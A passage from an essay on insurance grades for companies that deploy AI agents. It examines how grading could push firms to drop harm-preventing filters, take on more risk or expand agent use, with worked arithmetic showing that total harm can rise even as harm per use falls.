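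Dropping the filter in favor of a faster response becomes a problem when the filter also prevents harm that nobody can undo. Suppose that without the filter, the agent's emails would also reveal customers' private details, causing $8,000 of harm a year, and few of those customers would sue. A slow retailer that bought a faster response and dropped the filter would get a better grade and a lower premium, but total harm would rise from $6,500 to $10,000 a year. An insurer could counter this by also charging for frequent failures, as Trout and colleagues' pricing formula does. It would still struggle to discourage harm that never leads to a claim, so the schedule might need to require certain preventive measures whatever the company's score.

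A good grade could also encourage a company to take more risk. The fast retailer responds six and a half times as quickly as the slow one, but if it then let its agent handle six and a half times as much money, it would cancel the benefit of responding faster. A needed response time and usage-based premiums would both offer some protection against this.

The larger effect of grades may be on how many companies use agents at all. In a survey cited by Trout and colleagues, about 60 percent of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their adoption of AI because they worried about errors. Trout and colleagues want insurance to give such companies more confidence, but more use can raise total harm even if each use becomes safer. AIUC estimates that from 2023 to 2025, AI incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew about 350 percent a year. The number of incidents therefore quadrupled,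 even though incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent. Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions, but the same arithmetic applies to grades. If grading halved the harm from each agent and the added confidence led companies to use three times as many, total harm would rise by half. Society might still benefit overall, depending on how useful the additional agents were and how many mistakes people would have made doing the same work.
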